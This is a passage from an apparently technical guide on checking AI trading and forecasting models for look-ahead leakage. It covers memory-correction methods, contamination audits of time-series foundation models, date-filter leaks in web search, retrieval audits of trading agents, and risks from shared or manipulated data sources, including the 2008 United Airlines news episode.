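Suppose "buy" and "sell" are the only options, α is 0.5, and the score for "buy" is ahead by 1 with the full prompt and by 2 with the memory prompt. The adjusted lead is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and the probability of buying falls from 73% to 62%. But if "buy" leads by 2 with the full prompt and by 1 with the memory prompt, the adjusted lead rises from 2 to 2.5. The method then makes buying more likely, even though "buy" also led with the memory prompt. It doesn't always weaken a remembered answer, because it amplifies whatever the financial information seems to add to memory.

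FinCAD sets α separately for each company and date. It measures the model's usual confidence about the company on 12 past dates, then increases α only when the model is more confident than usual. For dates after the cutoff, α should fall towards zero and leave the model's decisions largely unchanged.

The researchers tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on five very large companies. In the model with the biggest correction, average backtest returns for 2010 to 2020 fell by 67.1%. A method that only damaged the model's judgement would also reduce returns, so the results for 2025, after the models' cutoffs, are a useful check. The average Sharpe ratios of the three larger models changed by no more than 0.10 that year.

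In a separate comparison of 11 models, FinCAD raised the rank correlation between backtest results and 2025 results from 0.779 to 0.846. That is a small improvement for so few models, so the method is better suited to narrowing a list of candidates than to estimating future profit.

FinCAD doesn't require retraining the model, but it needs a second calculation for every token. It also needs access to the model's full set of scores, which many commercial services don't provide. Merchant and Levy's alternative requires preparing examples of what to forget and what to keep, then training two small helper models on them.

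### Testing only after the cutoff

Starting the test after the cutoff removes remembered outcomes without changing the text or the model. The validator has to use a frozen version of the model, since a provider could later train it on the test period. Ideally the test starts in the first month when date-only recall is close to zero, and no earlier than the official cutoff.

Short samples are the main weakness. The number of standard errors between a strategy's average return and zero is roughly its Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 therefore needs about four years to reach two standard errors, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs about 16. Firms will usually want to replace a language model long before then. In Wang's earlier benchmark, the typical standard error of a single run's alpha was about 7.2% a year, so an alpha would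 have had to be at least around 14% a year to reach two standard errors.

Wang's later tests were also small, with only 75 announcements and 53 falls after every model's cutoff. No agent made reliable profits on them. An agent would have had to predict the direction of more than 62.7% of the announcements correctly to reach statistical significance, so the test could have missed a modest skill.

Forecasts can be tested sooner than profits. Gao and colleagues needed only the 7,568 headlines from 2024 to find that Llama 3.3's signal predicted next-day returns, with a coefficient more than six standard errors from zero. For the invented 500-stock model, the validator could freeze the headline scorer and run the same kind of test on headlines from after its training cutoff. A positive result would show that the scores contain real information about returns, but not that the whole strategy makes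 money after trading costs.

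## Testing pretrained forecasting models for overlapping data

A time-series foundation model is a neural network trained on many numerical series, such as electricity demand, web traffic and share prices, so that it can forecast a new series without further training. The user supplies recent values, such as a stock's last 1,000 daily prices, and the model continues the sequence. Like a language model, it may have learned from market history from after the forecast date. But because it works only with numbers, a validator can't ask it what happened to Kodak on a given date. The validator has to compare its training data with the test data, study its behavior, or test it on data that did not exist when its training ended.

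### Direct and indirect overlap

Overlap is direct if the test series itself was in the training data, and indirect if the training data included a related series from the same period. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and gives Germany's DAX and America's S&P 500 share indices during the COVID-19 crash as an example of related series.

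A simplified version shows how indirect overlap works. Suppose each index's weekly return, in percent, is the sum of a global shock with variance 4 and local news with variance 1, all independent. If neither part is predictable, the best forecast for the S&P 500 without overlapping data is zero, with an average squared error of 5.

Now suppose a model was trained on the DAX for the same period. A tester gives it the S&P 500's history up to the start of a given week. That history resembles the DAX's, so the model continues it the way the DAX continued. If the model has exactly learned the DAX's return for that week, its best forecast for the S&P 500 is 4/5 of that return. A 5% fall in the DAX gives a forecast of −4%, and the average squared error drops from 5 to 5 − 4²/5 = 1.8.

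The training data in this example never contained the S&P 500, so removing the test series from it can't remove the advantage. Removing the DAX may not help much if other markets remain. With six similar indices in the training data, the precision rule from the lorry-count example gives an error of 1 + 1/(0.25 + 6) = 1.16, and removing one raises it only to 1.19. A reliable remedy is to test on a period later than all the training data.

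### What overlap did in experiments

Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices. In one version of the training data, the stock series ended in December 2019, and in the other they ended in December 2020. Neither version included the S&P 500, which the model then forecast for 2020. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

Up to 1 May 2020, the average absolute error was about 190 index points with overlap and 217 without it. The version with overlap did better in eight of the ten runs. After 1 May, the averages were almost equal, at 108.7 and 108.3. The early gain is about 2.6 standard errors from zero, but the variation between seeds reflects only randomness in training, and all ten runs cover the same crash.

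One of the seven indices was the Dow Jones, whose 30 companies are also in the S&P 500, so the overlap was more direct than it would have been with foreign indices alone. The model may also have learned from the 2020 data what crashes look like in general. Testing both versions on the 2008 crash, which was in neither training set, would help separate the effect of those general patterns from that of information specific to 2020.

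In an experiment that Meyer and colleagues cite, Rodrigo and Ortiz found a larger effect in Madrid's public transport. Their model never received metro data, but its error in forecasting metro ridership was 43% lower when its training data for buses, roads and trains ran through the test period.

### Overlap in existing benchmarks

Direct overlap is common in published comparisons of these models. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets used by 22 models and found that only 6% had never been in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data. For example, some developers trained on an Australian electricity dataset that others used to test forecasts of supposedly unseen series.

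To find the overlaps, a validator has to compare the numbers themselves, because comparing dataset names isn't enough. The comparison has to allow for changes in scale and for daily data averaged into weeks. One electricity dataset appears under at least three names, and another is part of the Australian data divided by 1,000. Two collections contain ride-sharing datasets with the same name and year, but one records Uber journeys and the other Lyft journeys.

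Aksu and colleagues measured the effect of direct overlap by comparing two versions of their Moirai models, one whose training data contained 0.1% of the test data and one trained without any overlap. Meyer and colleagues calculated that the overlap version's average percentage error was 4 points lower for the small model, 13 for the medium one and 34 for the large one. The table behind these averages repeats six pairs of results for two datasets, probably through a copying error, but the gap for the large model is still 32 points without the repeats. The versions also differed in the rest of their training data, so overlap may not explain the whole gap.

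### TSFMAudit

A validator often has the model's weights but not its training data. In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) look for signs of direct overlap by training the model a little more on the dataset being tested. They reason that if the model has already trained on that dataset, it should relearn it quickly, with only small changes to its weights.

1. Fine-tune the model on the suspect dataset for ten passes.
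2. After each pass t, record the forecasting error ℓ_t and the distance w_t that the weights have moved from their starting values.
3. Divide the relative fall in error by that distance: efficiency = [(ℓ₀ − ℓ_t) / ℓ₀] / w_t.
4. Repeat the process with four reference models that have no pretraining on time series, and compare the results.
5. Use a logistic regression, fitted to datasets with known documentation, to turn the comparisons into a contamination score.
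6. Flag the dataset if its score is higher than that of every supposedly clean dataset in a calibration sample.

If the error falls from 1.0 to 0.6 while the weights move by 2, the efficiency is 0.4/2 = 0.2. If the weights have to move by 8 for the same improvement, the efficiency is 0.05. The reference models are needed because any model learns an easy series quickly, such as a smooth seasonal pattern. The method could still miss a dataset the model has thoroughly memorised, because the error would start low and have little room to fall.

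The researchers tested six foundation models on 137 datasets. They compared their method with ten simpler ones, most adapted from tests for language models. In the table below, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of contaminated datasets flagged and the share of clean ones cleared. The last column is the correlation between verdicts and labels. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of about 50% and a correlation of about 0.

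| Method | Balanced accuracy | Correlation with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Error before fine-tuning | 52.8% | 0.044 |
| Fall in error after fine-tuning | 52.2% | 0.055 |
| Error relative to one reference model (four versions) | 48.7% to 51.7% | −0.031 to 0.012 |
| Frequency pattern of the forecast errors (three versions) | 49.0% to 51.2% | 0.004 to 0.015 |
| Fine-tuning record without reference models | 53.9% | 0.032 |
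| TSFMAudit with all four reference models | 60.3% | 0.125 |

These figures are averages over the six foundation models. Pooling all the verdicts raises TSFMAudit's correlation to about 0.50, but that figure is misleading because, according to the models' documentation, three of them trained on 85% to 96% of the datasets and the other three on 9% to 14%. Across all 822 model-dataset pairs, a rule that flagged every dataset for the first three models and none for the others would have a correlation of 0.77 without examining any data.

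The researchers also ran TSFMAudit on 50 datasets that others assembled after the six models were released. It correctly cleared 292 of the 300 model-dataset pairs. If it clears clean datasets at the same rate in the main test, its balanced accuracy of 60.3% there means it catches only about 23% of contaminated ones. If a validator starts out thinking contamination is 50% likely, a flag would raise that probability to about 90%, but a clean result would lower it only to 44%.

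TSFMAudit's performance varied between models. Adding reference models helped most with TiRex, but no single reference gave a stable gain for TimesFM 2.0, and on average the references didn't help with Kairos. The original Moirai had only five datasets labelled clean, so its threshold was based on very few cases. The labels are also imperfect, because "clean" means only that the official documentation doesn't mention the dataset. They record only direct overlap, so the results don't show whether TSFMAudit could detect a model that learned about the S&P 500 from the DAX.

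### A case with partly documented training data

In *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, Brini (2026) had to judge contamination without full records. Realised volatility measures how much a price moved during a day, calculated here as the square root of the sum of squared five-minute returns. Brini compared nine foundation models with eight standard statistical models on 50 stocks, currencies and futures, forecasting 1, 5 and 22 trading days ahead. The main benchmark, Log-HAR, predicts the logarithm of volatility from its averages over the past day, week and month.

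Only one foundation model, Tiny Time Mixers (TTM), beat Log-HAR at every horizon, and its average loss was just 1.1% to 1.6% lower. No paper documents the training data for the releases of TTM, TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt that Brini tested. The developers of another model, Sundial, don't describe the contents of their own finance collection.

Brini gives three main reasons to think that contamination is unlikely to explain the results fully. One is that widespread contamination would have lifted many models, yet six of the nine never beat Log-HAR. Those six could still be contaminated, however. Overlap could reduce a model's loss from 20% above Log-HAR's to 5% above, and the model would still not beat Log-HAR.

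Brini also points out that TTM, with fewer than a million parameters, has the least capacity to memorise particular series. The Moirai results support this, since the small version gained least from overlap. But a model can benefit from indirect overlap without storing 50 separate histories. Volatility rose in almost every market in March 2020, and learning that one pattern might be enough to produce an edge of 1% or 2%.

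The remaining argument is that the known public training collections contain no realised volatility and very little financial data. Where the papers allow a count, finance makes up at most 0.09% of observations, except in Sundial, where it makes up 1.02%. However, a model could use ordinary prices to learn which periods were turbulent, and Brini accepts that this indirect exposure is possible. Small shares aren't very reassuring either, since the overlapping stock data in Meyer and colleagues' crash experiment made up less than 1% of the training observations, and Sundial's 1.02% amounts to about 10 billion observations.

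Brini also tested the effect of overlap directly, by comparing each foundation model's losses with those of four statistical models before and after the date its developer last changed its weights file. The foundation model's training data could not extend past that date, and the statistical models used only the 1,000 days before each forecast. If overlap had helped a foundation model, its losses should have risen relative to those of the statistical models after that date. None of the 27 tests, covering nine foundation models at three horizons, showed a statistically significant change.

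That result counts against a large effect, but the check could easily miss one the size of TTM's edge. At the one-day horizon, the small version of Chronos-Bolt lost about two percentage points relative to Log-HAR, and the test still put the change at only 1.61 standard errors. TTM's own lead over Log-HAR shrank or disappeared after its weights date:

| Forecast horizon | TTM's loss divided by Log-HAR's, before | After |
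|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.980 | 1.005 |
| 5 days | 0.988 | 0.997 |
| 22 days | 0.983 | 1.030 |

TTM's performance relative to the four control models did not worsen significantly, so Log-HAR may have forecast unusually well in the later period. That period covers only about 250 trading days, too few to tell whether this is the explanation.

In a separate split at January 2024, Chronos-Bolt and Moirai 2.0 did perform significantly worse after the split at the one-day horizon. Brini discounts this decline because it doesn't match the dates of the models' weights, November 2024 and August 2025. But training data can end long before a developer saves the final weights. If Chronos-Bolt's data ended in 2023, overlap would produce this kind of decline in 2024. Chronos-Bolt's partial recovery in 2025 is better evidence for Brini's view.

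Brini's broader finding that foundation models as a group do not outperform the statistical ones is fairly safe, because contamination would normally make the foundation models look more accurate. TTM's narrow win is less certain. At the one-day and five-day horizons, its advantage disappears once Brini corrects the average level of every model's forecasts, which suggests that it came more from better calibration than from remembered events. At 22 days, TTM remains the most accurate model after the correction.

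A more direct test compares a suspect model with one that could not have learned from later data. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares five sets of financial foundation models with a point-in-time benchmark, using identical numerical histories.

### Registering forecasts before the outcome

Training data can't include the test outcomes if the model makes its forecast before they exist. *TS-Arena* (2026) describes a public platform that enforces this with a deadline. For one set of German electricity series, the platform supplies the latest 1,000 values at 08:00 and accepts forecasts for the next day until 08:14, before the next quarter-hourly value appears. It rejects late entries and scores the rest once the outcomes are known. It also stores later corrections separately, so anyone can check which figures were available at the time.

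The deadline rules out direct and indirect overlap with the outcomes, even if nobody knows what the model was trained on. The platform's published ranking for 2025 offers weaker protection, because the organisers produced it afterwards by running each model on data from after its release. This prevents overlap only if the developers haven't updated the weights since release.

The ranking covers 186 energy series, and good results on them may not carry over to finance. Two earlier releases of TTM, the best foundation model in Brini's study, came 14th and 15th of 23 entries. The leading models' margins of error overlapped even after thousands of rounds.

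A trading firm could apply the same idea by sending a digest of each day's forecasts to an outside timestamping service before the market opens. The firm would have to register every version it tries, because the best of many worthless strategies can look profitable by chance.

Registration proves when a forecast was made, but not what information went into it. If the invented 500-stock model were receiving headlines before their release, its forecasts would still meet every deadline, and its register would look the same as that of a model with legitimate skill. The validator would have to compare the headlines' arrival times with their release times to find the early ones, then delay those and see whether the orders change.

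## Checking what trading agents retrieve while they run

The early headlines in the invented 500-stock model at least arrive through a feed that the validator can name, but an agent that searches the web may read different pages every day. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting agent that does such searches. At each step, the language model picks an action, such as searching the web, opening a page or fetching a data series, and the software adds the result to the model's input for the next step. The agent submits a probability after at most ten steps.

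The agent's later searches therefore depend on what it has already read. In five runs on one question, Murphy's agent started from a probability of 50% each time, but different searches led it to different evidence, and its estimates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The validator would learn almost nothing from an inventory entry that lists only "the web". The validator needs the log of searches and results, along with evidence that the material existed on the simulated date.

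### Testing the date filters of search engines

Many backtests rely on a search engine's date filter, which should return only pages from before a chosen date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters on 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. One question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. A language model wrote 10 to 20 searches for each question. The researchers set the filter to the day the question opened and downloaded about 100 pages per question. DuckDuckGo gave usable results for 389 of the 393 questions.

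A language model then scored each page for later information, from 0 (none, or nothing relevant) to 4 (the answer itself). The table shows the share of questions with at least one page at or above each level:

| Later information on the page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic, but uninformative | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| A weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Major information | 71.0% | 81.2% |
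| The answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

On 134 pages that people also labelled, the model's score matched theirs 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. Almost half the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained information from after the cutoff, compared with about 27% for 2025, probably because older pages had had longer to change. The earliest years of a long backtest are therefore the most exposed to this leakage.

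To measure the effect on forecasts, the researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers gave pages from Google to gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, for 93 questions that opened after its training cutoff. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as the 0.244 it scored with no pages. It scored 0.108 with pages that contained major later information or the answer.

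That gap probably overstates the damage to an ordinary backtest, because all 93 questions had at least one page that gave the answer and the model received only the leaky pages. On average, only 2.6 of the roughly 100 pages for each question gave the answer. An agent that opened ten of a question's pages at random would find the answer about 23% of the time, although search engines tend to put relevant pages first.

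Other audits have found much less leakage. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) estimates that 1.65% of its forecasting system's search results contained later information, with no material effect on accuracy. Murphy's agent used a date filter, a language model that looked for leaks, date limits on its data tools and a block on sites that publish the answers. A second model still found later information in 1.5% of the results that got through. Even at 1.5%, an agent that reads 40 results per decision would see at least one leak in 45% of decisions, if leaks are independent.

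*OWE-Bench* (2026) provides the most direct evidence for trading, from a check on 150 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With only a publication-date filter, a model beat the market price by 0.052 in Brier score. When its search service returned content as it stood before the cutoff, the model only matched the market, so its apparent advantage had come from the weak filter.

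### How later information gets through

El Lahib and colleagues identified four mechanisms:

- **Updated pages:** a missile database from 2017 passed a filter set to November 2021, although its owners had since added launches up to 2023.
- **Related-content boxes:** a 2016 article contained nothing new, but a box on the same page mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Telling absences:** a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, so a reader could infer that none had started by 2024.
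- **Wrong dates:** a page that gave 2020 as its last update said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

Checking the date printed on each page would miss the last of these, and when the leak is an absence, there is no sentence to delete. Removing leaky pages after the search can also distort the test. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the original version of an updated page may have pointed to the wrong outcome. A forecaster at the time would have had to weigh that misleading evidence, so deleting the page makes the test too easy.

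A filter that has access to the outcome can itself cause a leak. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports that the filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) is given each question's answer, and that it once withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination because the forecast matched the outcome. In Wang, Wang and Deng's own benchmark, FABench, a language model judges each page's timing without access to the question or the answer. It withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages.

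Headlines, like closing prices, need a more precise time stamp than a date. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that imprecise time stamps in an agent's document store can put future information into old queries. Wang measured the effect in the 2026 part of the trading benchmark with a simple rule that bought after good company news and sold short after bad news. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when headlines and prices were matched by calendar date and it traded at the close. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when it could see headlines only after publication and traded at the next opening price.

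Most of the difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the close, too late to trade at the closing price. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a forecasting agent that can retrieve any article dated on or before the forecast day in Coordinated Universal Time. That may be adequate for forecasting events by day, but under the same rule an agent trading at New York's 4 p.m. close could read articles published several hours later.

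### Search rankings that reflect later events

An agent can learn about later events from the order of its search results, even when every page was written before those events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with the dates restricted to before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned articles on American politics, although the date had no strong link to politics until the Capitol riot of 2021. The researchers strongly suspect that later events shaped these rankings, but they can't prove it without knowing what the search engine would have returned at the time.

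The same thing could happen with shares. Suppose an agent searches old news for "possible takeover targets" and today's search engine ranks one company first because people later read a lot about its sale. Each article passes the date check, but the ranking gives the agent a hint that the company would be sold.

Freezing the content doesn't remove this bias. *OWE-Bench* reports that, in a test on matched pairs of research papers and software packages, its dated search service slightly favoured those that became prominent after the cutoff, about as much as live search did. Paleka and colleagues recommend a simple word-matching formula or an older ranking model, though either may find fewer useful pages. FABench's archive uses word matching and calculates how common each word is from only those documents that predate the cutoff.

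### Leaks between components

In a backtest with several agents, one agent can pass another information from after the simulated date without including its date. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes 44 agents that divide a portfolio among 18 asset classes. One agent searches the web and writes a report on the economy, which the agents for each asset class then read. If the economy agent reads a page that was updated after the simulated date, the later information could affect all 18 return forecasts. A validator who examined only the asset-class agents' own searches would miss this.

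A language model acting as a judge can also introduce hindsight. In Ang and colleagues' system, each asset-class agent estimates future returns by several standard methods, and a judge chooses or blends the results. For American growth stocks in March 2026, the estimates ranged from 3.2% to 13.3% a year, and the judge's final estimate was 6.2%. In a backtest, a judge whose training data included the outcome could pick the most accurate figure in that range, even if every method used correctly dated data. Ang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and don't present their results as a backtest. They also warn that agents built on the same language model may share errors, so agreement among them is weak evidence that a forecast is sound.

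Notes and search histories from earlier runs can also expose an agent to later information. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, tested a search system that ranked documents using its records of similar past searches. They changed only which records the system could use, keeping the documents and query fixed. When it could also use records of searches made after the query, it found more of the relevant documents in all 12 set-ups, by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

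With only earlier searches available, this kind of memory made the results 6.6 to 14.4 points worse than no memory. Leaked later searches hid between a third and half of that harm, so a developer who used the full history might have kept a component that should be removed. In a separate test with a memory that did help, including later records exaggerated the benefit. The experiments tested document retrieval, not trading, and most used an artificial order of queries. With real time stamps, the gain was 2.7 points.

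Zhou and colleagues propose dating each stored item by the latest information that contributed to it, much as Fonseca's checker does for calculations. If an agent writes a note about a trade on 3 March and later adds the profit as of 20 March, the whole note counts as available from 20 March. A backtest is invalid if any decision uses a stored item dated after it, even if removing that item wouldn't change the score. The validator should also clear the agent's memory between backtests, because notes from one run over 2022 would give the next run that year's outcomes.

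### Auditing a decision

To find out whether retrieved material affected a trade, the validator can audit the decision in four steps:

1. Save everything the model receives, including search results, pages, tool outputs, messages and stored notes. Record when the agent retrieved each item and when the source says it was published.
2. Put the saved material in a frozen archive and replay the decision several times.
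3. Remove one document at a time and replay the decision again.
4. Compare the documents the agent cites with those whose removal changes the trade.

The record should include search results that the agent never opened. In FABench, Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one full page per question, yet search improved its forecasts, so it probably relied on the excerpts in the results. Ang and colleagues also recommend keeping the exact prompts, outputs and model versions.

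For past dates that nobody recorded, the validator has to assemble an archive from old copies. FABench's archive contains about 20.1 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood before 1 July 2026. *Hindcast* (2026) uses about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, and keeps the original text even if someone later edits or deletes it. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, is less suitable for large tests. According to *TimeWarp* (2026), the Wayback Machine limits the rate of requests and returns errors for pages it never saved.

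An archive can be useful without covering the whole web. Across eight models, FABench's archive alone gave about four-fifths of the improvement that the archive and screened web search gave together. The archive fell short on technology, health and culture, but not on finance or economics.

The replay software needs its own test for leaks of later data. Wang adapted the two-run test by replacing the prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, replaying each agent's recorded replies, and checking that what the agent saw up to that day was unchanged. This caught all 48 planted leaks when the chosen days were decision days. But the agents decided only every fifth trading day, and a version with fixed test days missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

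Suppose an invented agent buys a chipmaker's shares in 16 of 20 replays. The validator then removes each of three documents in turn:

| Document removed | Did the agent cite it? | Purchases in 20 replays |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 16 |
| Company results | Yes | 15 |
| Broker's note | Yes | 16 |
| Industry page, updated three weeks after the decision | No | 7 |

The fall from 16 purchases to seven is about 3.2 standard errors, so it is probably not chance. The agent's stated reasons would have led the validator to the wrong documents. As with correlated columns, the validator should also remove the two cited documents together, in case the broker's note repeats the company's results.

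The result also depends on whether the agent may search again after the document is removed. Keeping its later searches fixed isolates the effect of the document's own text. Letting it search again includes the effect of any pages the document led it to, but the agent may find the same fact elsewhere and make the same trade.

An agent's stated reasons can still reveal sources missing from the record. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a trading model that could see company names justified orders with facts its inputs didn't contain, including a jump in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC's share price on a particular day. When the researchers hid the names but kept the numbers, the model cited only the numbers. A cited fact that appears nowhere in the saved material probably came from the model's weights.

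As in other intervention tests, the validator should compare trades as well as profits. In Wang's benchmark, all five models that traded more than a few times favoured stocks with positive news. But when Wang tested two models with the headlines removed or swapped for another company's, they earned just as much.

### Limiting agents to approved operations

A firm can also prevent some leaks by restricting what the agent can do. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, describes an agent that can't write code or search the web. It builds trading strategies from a register of approved operations, such as "calculate the return over the past 252 days". None of these operations can read a future price, and the software checks every request and returns an error if an operation or setting isn't allowed.

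Gencay tested whether statistical checks could also catch leaks. He planted a strategy, unavailable to the agent itself, that used the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the years used for design and 51.5 in the later test years. It also passed the Deflated Sharpe Ratio test, which corrects for lucky choices by requiring stronger results when someone has tried many strategies, but does not correct for leaks.

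The register also records every strategy the agent tries. In one search with 102 recorded trials, the agent's best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in the design years but only 0.18 later. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio, calculated using only the design years and the number of trials, was already below its usual threshold.

Gencay also found that, with the register, 99 of 100 proposals from GPT-4.1 were valid, compared with none of 60 from a version that wrote whole plans without checks along the way. This result is less relevant to leakage because it shows that immediate error messages help a model write usable plans, but doesn't measure how often an unrestricted agent would have used future data.

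The restriction considerably limits what the agent can do. Gencay's main searches used only price and volume features, leaving out news and company accounts, and the agent couldn't invent a calculation that wasn't on the register. An agent meant to find overlooked documents would lose most of its value under this restriction. The register also can't correct faults in the data behind it. Gencay started from a present-day list of 453 companies, so most firms that had failed were missing. He discloses this and argues that the omission should have helped the agent's strategies, which failed anyway.

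A compromise is to make search with a date cutoff one of the approved operations. In *OWE-Bench*, the agent has no network access, and a separate service applies the cutoff to every search. The service returned none of 1,100 test items created after their cutoffs, but an audit of the text found material that was from after the cutoff or could not be dated in three of 300 sessions searching research papers and one of 300 searching software libraries. *AlphaBet* also lets the agent open only articles from its current search results and checks their dates again.

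For the 500-stock model, the builders could replace open web search with an archive of licensed news, with each article time-stamped to the minute. The validator would have a complete list of the documents the agent could reach, though not of what it learned in training. The agent would lose access to company websites and specialist pages outside the archive. The builders could add those sources one at a time, after checking their dates and the firm's right to use them.

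## Risks, rules and controls when inputs are not fully known

After all these checks, a validator may still have sources that nobody can fully trace, such as a vendor's undisclosed estimates or outcomes stored in a language model's weights. The firm then has to decide whether to trade anyway. A source might change without anyone noticing, or an outsider might influence it. Several models might depend on it and sell at the same time. The firm might also have no right to use it.

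### When a source changes or stops

A feed that freezes can do more damage than one that disappears. Take the earlier model that forecasts an electronics maker's return as (1/6)S + (4/6)U, where S is a consumer survey and U is the undeclared lorry count. Its average squared error is 0.17 while both series work. If the lorry count stops, the error depends on how the program fills the gap:

| What the program does | Average squared error |
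|---|---|
| Switches to a model fitted on the survey alone | 0.50 |
| Keeps the old weights and enters zero | 0.72 |
| Keeps the old weights and repeats the last value | 1.28, once demand has moved on |

Entering zero leaves the forecast at S/6, which misses five-sixths of the movement in demand. Repeating an old value adds unrelated noise of (4/6)² × 1.25, or 0.56, on average. The model with the frozen feed is worse than forecasting zero every day, which would give an error of 1. The program reports no fault in either case, and staff who don't know that the lorry count is an input have no reason to switch to the survey-only model.

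A vendor can also change what a field means, or attach a wrong date to an item, while the feed keeps running. In 2008 a wrong date on a news article led to a sudden fall in an airline's shares.

### The United Airlines story of 2008

On 8 September 2008, shares in the parent company of United Airlines fell by as much as 76% within minutes, after an article about its 2002 bankruptcy resurfaced as news. *Sell the rumour, buy the fact* (Marshall, Visaltanachoti and Cooper, 2012) traces the story back to about 1 a.m. the previous day, when someone opened the old article on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper. Traffic was so low at that hour that this one visit probably put the article on the site's list of most-viewed business stories.

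Google's indexing program found the article there at 1:37 a.m. and treated it as new. The article had no standard dateline, and Google said the page showed the date 7 September 2008, according to Pinsent Masons.

The article then sat online for about 33 hours without affecting the shares, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008). At 10:53 on Monday morning, an employee of a financial research firm sent a summary to users of Bloomberg terminals, which many professional traders use to follow the news. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) records a price of $11.85 at that time and a low of $3.00 at 11:00. The price had recovered to about $8 when Nasdaq halted trading at 11:07, and it closed at $10.92, down 11.2% on the day. The article mentioned a share price of 97 cents, so comparing that with the current price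 would have exposed the mistake.

The role of automated trading is much less certain than that of automated search. A *New York Times* article, reposted in PeaceWorks' *Financial Trading by Machines that Capture "Emotional Context"* (2008), blames most of the damage on the interaction between programs that gather news and programs that trade. It relies on comments from Andrew Lo, a finance professor who was developing news-based algorithms with Thomson Reuters, and from executives at trading-technology companies, and it cites no order records. In the *Wall Street Journal*, Ovide and Vascellaro's *UAL Story Blame Is Placed on Computer* (2008) also gives automated trades a role but calls the circumstances murky.

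Others doubted parts of this account or suggested different sellers. Derman, in *Artificial Intelligence/ Natural Stupidity*, was sceptical that programs had sold the shares because of the headline. Stassi (2008), in *United stock plunges on really big oops*, raised the possibility of automatic stop-loss orders, which sell a holding once its price falls to a set level. Lei and Li (2012), in *Short‐lived information and order strategies*, found that investors used intermarket sweep orders, which favour speed over price. Computers often send such orders, but people can too.

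Programs that read websites directly had 83 minutes of Monday trading to act on the article, but the price barely moved until the summary reached Bloomberg. Carvalho and colleagues date the sharp fall from about 10:57, four minutes after the summary appeared, which would be very slow for a program that trades on headlines. Marshall and colleagues place the start of the decline closer to 10:53, which makes automated selling more plausible.

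It is well established that software made an old article look new and that a person then passed it to traders. Programs that follow prices probably joined the selling once it began, but there is no good evidence that they started it.

### Sources that outsiders can influence

Some investors suspected that someone had manipulated web traffic to spread the United story, but the newspaper's owner said it had no indication of fraud. Even if this was an accident, it shows how little it can take to change a source. The danger is greatest when many people can alter a source, few check it and a single item can move a large position. In the invented 500-stock model, anyone in the research department could edit the forgotten sector-weight table and so change which energy companies the fund bought.

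False information can also affect a model that never reads it. In April 2013 a false tweet about a bombing at the White House briefly drove down American stocks. Fortune's *Tweet retreat* (2013) reports an analysis by Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex, who found that the first high-frequency traders reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. Because their programs usually respond within milliseconds, Hunsader thought people had made the first trades and programs following the market had then added to the selling.

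Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, asked in his speech *Monsters in the deep* (Hall, 2024) whether a tiny change in prices, accidental or malicious, could flip a neural network's signal from "buy" to "strong sell". The evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers made a network mistake a panda for a gibbon by changing the picture in ways people couldn't see. Hall presents the trading version as a possible future risk.

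One defence is to require independent confirmation before a single item can change a large position. The time this takes matters to firms that compete on speed, but the 500-stock model scores its stocks after the close and trades the next morning, so the fund could spend an hour checking an extreme headline with almost no disruption to its trading.

### Models that sell together

A hidden source shared by several models can make a firm's risk much larger than it appears. Suppose a firm divides its money equally among ten models, each with a daily return that has a standard deviation of 1%. If the returns are independent, the combined standard deviation is 1% / √10, or 0.32%. If a shared source gives every pair of models a correlation of 0.3, it is

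√(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) × 1% = 0.61%

The firm's risk has nearly doubled, although no single model has become riskier. The alleged copying of forecasts between Two Sigma's models could have had this effect.

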